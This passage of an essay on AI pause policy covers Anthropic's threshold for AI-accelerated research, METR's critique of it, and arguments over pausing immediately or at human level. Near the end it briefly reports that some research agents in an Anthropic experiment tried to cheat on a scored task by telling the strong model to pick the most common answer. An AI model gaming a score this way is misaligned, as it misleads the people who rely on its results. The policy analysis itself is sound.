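Anthropic is a real example of a company approaching a point it named in advance, because its policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In August the company did not yet believe that AI had made its research twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In November METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that, from her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. The measurements alone aren't enough to settle such a question. If a rule applied when research went twice as fast, the estimate of 1.9 would fall just short, but its confidence interval extends well above and well below two. If the rule counted only the part of the increase that AI caused, and that part was 80 percent, the estimate would drop to about 1.7.

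A threshold set at the point where AI fully replaces researchers could be reached too late, because AI could greatly accelerate research before then. In May, METR (2026) criticized the AI research section of Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking this possibility. METR later found that roughly this had happened.

It is also unclear what would happen after everyone agreed that a company had crossed a threshold. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi describes Anthropic's 2026 policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because the company can change it at any time. Anthropic has called for a slower pace, which gives it stronger reason than most companies to take its own limits seriously. But outsiders still have to trust it, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its findings.

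### Whether to pause at once or at human level

Some people who want a pause would wait until AI reaches roughly human level. They think AI is unlikely to be catastrophic before then, and that safety researchers could make the best use of a limited pause when they had advanced models to study and thousands of AI assistants to help. Until then, people would keep benefiting from better AI.

Others want to pause as soon as possible, partly because they think it will be harder later. They give several reasons:

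- AI at human level would be worth so much money that companies would lobby hard against a pause and governments would be tempted to let them continue.
- AI that could speed up safety research could also speed up research on making AI more capable, and probably by more, because progress in ability is easier to measure.
- Someone with a powerful model and a few computers might do research that used to need a large team, so a secret project would be harder to find.
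- A world in which AI could do most jobs might be so disrupted that plans made today would no longer work.

They also doubt that a leading company would stop by itself at the right moment. It would certainly lose money by stopping, and perhaps its lead, while continuing would carry only an uncertain risk of disaster. People who have to choose between a sure loss and an uncertain one can easily persuade themselves that the risk is small.

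The main counterargument is that many people already dislike AI and would dislike it much more if it took their jobs. By the time AI reached human level, public anger might do more to make a pause possible than money did to prevent it. Nobody has good evidence about which would be stronger. The anger might also lead to a different policy, such as payments to people who lost their jobs, which would not halt research.

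Pausing now would also be difficult. President Trump called fears about AI's risks "a hoax" in September and rejected new rules, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Supporters of an immediate pause would have to change his policy, then reach an agreement with China, and then bring in other countries. These steps would take time whenever they began, so people who want to stop at human level would also have to start negotiating well before AI got there. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks the world would benefit from being able to slow down the most advanced AI or pause it for a while.

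The case for delaying a pause depends heavily on how much AI could speed up safety research, as a rough calculation shows. If a pause would last two years whenever it started, and human-level AI would make safety research five times as fast as today's AI does, then pausing at human level would produce ten years' worth of research at the current rate, compared with two years' worth from pausing now. On that measure alone, someone who gave an immediate pause a 30 percent chance of happening should prefer to wait if the later pause had more than a 6 percent chance. This ignores any harm that AI does in the meantime and the possibility that AI passes the intended level before anyone notices. Someone who thought that waiting carried a substantial risk of catastrophe could accept the factor of five and still want to pause now.

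There is little evidence for a factor as large as five. In Anthropic's experiment with the two human researchers, the agents' best method did well on new mathematical tasks and less well on coding, according to Blockchain.News. The method produced no statistically significant improvement when the company tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its ordinary production systems. Some agents also tried to cheat, for example by telling the strong model to choose the most common answer. Anthropic caught them, but the task had a numerical score. Much safety research has none, so people would have to judge AI's proposals themselves, which becomes harder as AI begins to know more than they do.

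How companies divide their computing power matters too. In a sample week in July, about 6 percent of the computing Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety, though Business Today reports that the company considers this a conservative estimate. If better AI speeds up all research and that share stays the same, work on making AI more capable will speed up along with safety research. A pause at human level would let companies move nearly all of that computing to safety, which is the best argument for pausing then. But a pause at that point would also mean asking companies to stop their most profitable research just when it was going fastest.
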